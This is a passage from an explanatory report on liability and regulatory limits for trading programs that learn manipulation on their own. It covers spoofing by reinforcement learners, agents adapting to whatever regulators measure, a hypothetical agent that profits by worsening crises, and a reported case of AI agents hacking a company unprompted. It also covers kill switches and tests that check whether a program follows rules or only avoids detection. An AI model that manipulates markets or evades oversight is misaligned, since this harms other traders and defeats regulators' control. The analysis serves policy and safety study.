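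Whether the developer should have known is a separate question, and the answer has changed. A developer in 2015 could plausibly have said that nobody expected a program to invent spoofing. Since then, Byrd has published an experiment in which one did, Cartea and colleagues have proved that spoofing can be the best strategy in a model, and the AFM has warned trading firms about the risk. A professional would now find it difficult to call it unforeseeable. However, a simple prohibition in the code might not have been enough, because, as Byrd puts it, there are examples of spoofing "but no programmable definition".

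The trader who supervises the program is in a different position by the end of the first day, when its fill rates, 0.1% for large orders and 35% for small ones, are close to Coscia's. If the trader sees these rates, understands that the large orders help the small ones trade, and restarts the program the next morning, it's fair to say the trader now intends the cancellations. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore judges likewise considered what the programmer had learned up to the moment of the trade, though that was a contract case. A trader who sees only a daily profit figure may still not know how the large orders affect the small ones.

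American courts normally judge a company by what its employees did and intended in their work. If no employee intended the cancellations, the firm probably hasn't broken the spoofing ban, even though it chose the reward, keeps the profit, and so seems the natural party to blame.

Rule 180.1 is more promising for a regulator, because a firm that ignores well-known warnings could be reckless. But the deception in Coscia's case lay in his plan to cancel his orders, and if nobody had such a plan, the firm's lawyers could argue that there was no deception to be reckless about. The regulator could reply that a display of false demand misleads other traders regardless of anyone's plans. No court seems to have settled this.

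The broker probably knows least about the program, since it has no access to the reward or the training. But it handles every order and could calculate the fill rates as easily as the trader. To convict it of aiding and abetting, prosecutors would have to prove knowledge, which they failed to do with Thakkar. A broker that receives an alert about the pattern and ignores it is therefore at greater legal risk than one that never checks.

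On the first day, perhaps nobody in this example has broken the American spoofing ban. In the EU, the firm would probably have manipulated the market from the first misleading order, because it placed orders likely to give a false signal and would struggle to show that this was accepted practice. It is less clear which individuals would also be liable. The EU regulation covers people who take part in the decision to carry out the activity, but here people decided only to run the program, which selected the orders.

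An examiner could still investigate what the program was doing. If a Q-learning program stores its values in a table, the entries show whether the expected reward rises or falls when the large order trades. If the reward falls, the program is using that order much as Coscia used his. If it rises, the tactic may be the round-trip manipulation that Cartea and colleagues distinguish from spoofing. The examiner could use either result to test a firm's claim that the large orders were genuine, though neither shows what a person intended.

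### No known charges so far

No authority appears to have charged a firm over manipulation that its program learned. Recent spoofing cases still involve people, such as a hedge fund founder who in June 2026 was facing five years in prison (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*).

The simplest explanation for the lack of known cases is that few learned agents choose their own orders in live markets. But a case could also have gone unrecognised. A regulator that settles with a firm over a pattern of cancelled orders may have no reason to ask whether a person wrote the tactic or a program learned it, and the firm may prefer not to explain.

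*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, makes the stronger claim that spoofing by trading agents, intended or not, "arises often". The studies it cites for this, including Byrd's, are simulations, so they can't show how often spoofing happens on real exchanges.

The CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October 2026 on autonomous trading agents and the oversight their trades might need (EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026)). An incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction prompted Joseph Hall, of the law firm Davis Polk, to ask whether anything could replace scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime (*Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*).

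### Proposals for closing the gap

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that self-learning programs can defeat market abuse laws that rely on intent and causation, because people can't fully explain why such a program acts as it does. The intent test also gives firms a reason not to examine their programs closely, because a firm that finds spoofing must stop or risk prosecution, but if it never looks, it keeps the profit and can still deny intent. The main proposals all try to reduce the benefit of not knowing.

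Under a negligence standard, a firm would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a week of extra testing costs $50,000 and would reduce the chance of $10 million of harm by two percentage points. The expected saving is $200,000, so a careful firm would do the test. In practice, nobody knows how much the test would reduce the risk. Neither Byrd's experiments nor the theorem by Cartea and colleagues gives the probability that a learner will spoof in a real market. Without it, a court would probably judge the firm by what other firms usually do, and a negligent firm would look normal if the whole industry tested too little.

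Under strict liability, the firm would pay for manipulation by its program however careful it had been. A regulator wouldn't have to prove what anyone intended, and liability would fall on the party that chooses the reward and can switch the program off. But setting the penalty is difficult. If a tactic earns $1 million and authorities catch one case in five, taking back the profit leaves an expected gain of $800,000. Removing the incentive would require a payment of $5 million, which might bankrupt a small firm that had done everything it reasonably could. Large penalties could also discourage honest market making. Weak deterrence is still a problem, though. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that present EU rules already leave the market to bear the cost of manipulation.

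A limited form of strict liability seems easier to defend. The firm would always return the profit, and would pay a further penalty only if it had been careless or worse. Even a blameless firm has a weak claim to keep money that its program made by misleading others. Having to return the profit wouldn't deter much by itself, but the rule would give a regulator something to enforce on the first day of the example, when nobody yet knows what the program is doing.

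Legislators could also define the offence by its effects, as the EU largely does, and leave intent to the criminal courts. But honest orders can have the same effects. A fund that bids for 4,000 shares and then changes its mind has displayed the same demand as a spoofer. Regulators can look for repeated patterns, but a learner may adapt to whatever they measure, as Byrd's penalised agents perhaps did. Effects tests can also cover conduct that a court hesitates to punish. Norway's Supreme Court, for example, acquitted the Timber Hill traders although their trades fell within the ban.

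A duty to test programs before deployment would apply earlier. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that regulation should cover a system's whole life, from development onwards. A test for spoofing could run the program in a simulated market and look for the kind of evidence used in the Coscia case, such as how often its small and large orders trade and what makes it cancel orders. If the test revealed spoofing, the firm would know before the program reached an exchange, and couldn't plead ignorance if it deployed the program anyway.

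The reliability of such a test depends on its simulator. A simulator that only replays recorded orders may reveal no manipulation, as in Mizuta's experiment. A program that keeps learning after deployment may also pass the test and later learn to spoof. The most serious risk is that passing protects firms from liability, which would encourage them to use the least realistic simulator a regulator will accept. The duty would work better if a pass counted as evidence of care but didn't entitle the firm to keep the profit.

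## Limits placed on trading programs

A firm can test a program thoroughly and still install it wrongly. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its servers was still running old code.

### Knight Capital's unwanted orders

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's order of October 2013 gives this account of the failure:

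1. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to tell Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg.
2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.
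3. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
4. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.
5. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. The flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

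SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Knight lost about $1.16 a share on 397 million shares, mostly because its orders pushed prices against it and it then had to undo the positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Paying half of a one-cent spread on the same shares would have cost only about $2 million.

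The money Knight lost went to whoever sold to it at inflated prices or bought from it at depressed ones. The SEC noted that some traders got better prices than they otherwise would have and others got worse ones, but it didn't name those who gained. According to press reports at the time, Goldman Sachs bought Knight's leftover positions at a discount.

Other traders' programs profited from this malfunction without needing to detect it. A market maker that raises its quotes after every purchase, as Timber Hill's program did, automatically charges more and more to a buyer that never stops.

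### What the SEC found

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to have pre-trade controls. These controls must reject orders that look erroneous or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule.

Knight checked incoming customer orders but did not compare them with the orders leaving SMARS. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have caught nothing.

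A limit on the total position would have worked. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any automatic control. If the final positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

The SEC also found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

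### Testing before deployment

Since 2018, EU rules under MiFID II, the main law on Europe's securities markets, have required firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. A firm must check, away from the live market, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must then start the algorithm with preset limits on its orders and positions. Every year, the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

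Such tests can catch coding errors and systems that fail under load. They might not have caught Knight's fault, because the new code worked on the seven servers that had it. Knight needed a check that all eight servers were running the same version.

Testing is less effective against a learned exploit. The simulator may be unrealistic, and if the owner asked only for profit, it is hard to say which profitable behavior is "unintended."

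A program that keeps learning can also drift away from the version that was tested. Suppose a firm retrains its program every night but repeats the full tests only after a large change. After 250 small changes, the program may behave very differently from the version that passed, without any single change having required a new test. The firm could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested. According to *the last human trade*, a blog post by the investment firm Syz Group, ESMA warned in a February 2026 supervisory briefing that repeated recalibrations could together have material market effects that no firm intends.

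Testing takes time, and it can delay a repair as well as a new strategy. It is hard to establish whether the EU requirement has reduced the number of malfunctions, because firms don't publish the faults they find.

### Checks on each order

The EU rules also require pre-trade controls on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends. A price check would have stopped B2C2's sales in Singapore at 250 times the market rate, but not the two Norwegian day traders, who placed small orders at the prices Timber Hill's program was quoting.

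These controls work best when staff can't override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader saw warnings but could dismiss them, and no control rejected the whole basket.

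Each check adds a little delay, which matters when 5 to 10 microseconds can decide a race between traders. A broker that checks orders carefully could lose high-speed customers to one that doesn't. The market access rule reduces this problem by requiring checks from every broker with direct access. Strict limits can also reject legitimate orders, especially when prices are moving fast.

Limits on messages protect an exchange's systems and can make tactics like speculative triggering on Eurex unprofitable. They do little against spoofing, which can work with few messages. On the day of the flash crash, Navinder Sarao's program changed its orders fewer than three times a second on average, while Eurex allows 30,000 packets.

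Charging for messages can hurt ordinary traders. Malinova, Park and Riordan studied a Canadian regulator's 2012 decision to base some of its fees on the number of messages a firm sent. The total number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, and the spread rose by 9%, probably because market makers send many messages to keep their quotes current and a fee per message makes this more expensive.

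### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a program's unexecuted orders and stops it from sending more. EU rules require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange where it trades.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its technology staff looked for the fault in a live system. Stopping SMARS immediately would have prevented most of the loss, even if nobody yet understood the problem. But a manual switch has no effect until someone notices a problem and is willing to use it. An automatic trigger, such as a loss limit, is faster but sometimes stops a program that is working correctly.

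The switch also doesn't undo trades the program has already made. If the program was halfway through a hedge, stopping it can increase the firm's risk. If many firms stop trading at once, they can also hurt the market, as happened in the flash crash.

A kill switch does little to stop a profitable exploit, because the program's owner doesn't want to use it. Sarao, for example, could switch off his own program, but he kept switching it back on for years.

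### Price bands and halts

American exchanges began introducing price bands for individual shares in April 2013. Trades can't take place outside the band. For most large companies' shares, it normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the past five minutes, so if the average is $50, the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

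A band can stop a sudden jump but not a steady climb, because the average follows the price. A share that rises 0.5% a minute stays inside a 5% band, yet gains 25% in 45 minutes. The bands might have slowed Knight's fastest price moves but let slower ones through. Most of the exploits in earlier sections involve much smaller moves. The Timber Hill tactic, for example, moves the price by only about 2.5%.

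The bands can also interfere with legitimate trading. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, they caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. A market maker can't easily value a fund while some of its holdings aren't trading, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

In the United States, a market-wide halt stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. These pauses give people time to find buyers and check their programs, but they also prevent investors who need cash from selling.

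A trading halt may speed up the fall that triggers it, as traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. On 7 January both were triggered within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the system that night. This suggests that the limits sped up the fall, though prices might have fallen anyway. A learned agent could also exploit a known trigger as a quirk of its environment, by pushing the price towards it for profit.

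### Cancelling trades afterwards

An exchange can cancel a trade if the price was plainly wrong. After Knight's malfunction, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to bear the rest of its losses.

A lower threshold would help the firm that made the mistake, but it would harm the traders who help to stop a crash. Suppose a share normally worth $100 falls to $60. A trader buys it and soon sells it for $90, a gain of $30. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader has sold a share without owning one and may have to buy it back at $100. The gain becomes a loss of $10. Traders who expect this will be reluctant to buy during a crash.

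Canceling trades can't undo most spoofing or latency arbitrage, since those trades happen at ordinary prices. It also reduces firms' incentive to be careful. Knight, for example, would have had less reason to check its servers if it could have counted on getting its money back.

### Could a program learn to profit from a crisis?

All the limits described so far are already in force somewhere. The Bank of England has been asking whether learned agents will need other limits, partly because it worries about their incentives. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech giving his own views, he imagined a program called Flo that predicts other traders' orders. He suggested that Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so learn to make a shock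 worse.

A trading program could profit by making a crisis more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that it makes $10,000 on a calm day and $500,000 on a day of crisis, when spreads are wide and many investors have to sell. Bad news arrives that has a 20% chance of causing a crisis, and the program can raise that chance to 40% by selling heavily, at a cost of $50,000. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × $490,000, or $98,000, so the expected gain after the cost of selling is $48,000. The program shows no sign of this strategy on calm days.

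Hall therefore wanted firms to use hostile stress tests to search for such hidden incentives, and to repeat the tests as programs change. He stressed that he was describing a possible future, not anything he had seen in the market. The training method also matters because, as in Mizuta's experiment, a program trained only on recorded prices couldn't learn how its own sales affect the market. The closest experimental evidence is probably the simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, where planning programs learned to create and burst bubbles.

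The Bank's public position has become more cautious. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of quotes (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Both statements can be true, since the first was about current use and the second about what agents could do.

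The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents that show how hard it is to control individual AI agents and the interactions between them. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of such agents in systemically important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wants safeguards to increase as agents are given more authority.

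Business Quarter also describes a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures don't show how many agents trade.

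### Proposals for new limits

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised two possible limits as questions for research in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). One was a market-wide safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, for use if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. The other was to include public policy aims in the agents' objectives. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

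British trading firms must already be able to cancel all their orders, so a new kill switch would be most useful if it worked across firms. Exchanges in Britain and the EU require members to mark orders that come from algorithms, so an exchange could in principle stop only those orders. But stopping them would also remove most of the market makers' quotes. And if the problem is herding, there may be no faulty model to switch off, because each agent may be doing what its owner wanted.

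The Bank of England is testing for herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to study AI portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden said the aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The findings could support more specific rules than a general switch, provided the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

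### Repairing the market, restricting the trader or changing the objective

Each of these limits works in one of three places: the market, the trader's access to it, or the program's training.

Fixing a quirk in the market removes the profit from exploiting it, whether a person or a program found it, and a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Examples include batch auctions and a market maker correcting a bad pricing rule. But somebody has to know about the quirk first, and the fix can create another one, as Canada's speed bump seems to have done. Some quirks are also side effects of something useful, such as the order book information that spoofers abuse.

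Limits on a trading program work even when nobody understands its tactics. A position limit would have contained Knight's malfunction, and it would also cap the damage from an unforeseen exploit, so it is the best first defence against a learned agent. But a small exploit can stay within the limit indefinitely, and a thousand agents can all sell at once without any of them exceeding its own limit. A limit tight enough to prevent that would also prevent a lot of ordinary trading.

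Changing the training objective could remove a program's incentive to send the harmful order. In the crisis example, a penalty worth more than $48,000 would make calm trading the better choice. Hall suggested teaching programs to respect the regulators' rule book, much as Anthropic trains a language model on a written constitution. He also wanted tests of whether a program has learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught.

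Choosing what to penalise is difficult, as it was for Byrd's spoofing penalties. A penalty for making a crisis worse would be even harder to define, because the firm would have to estimate how prices would have moved without its trades. Investigators couldn't settle that question for Sarao's orders even years after the flash crash.

A firm that accepts lower profits to keep the market stable may lose investors to one that doesn't. A rule for all firms would remove that disadvantage, but supervisors could enforce it only if they could examine how each firm trains its programs.
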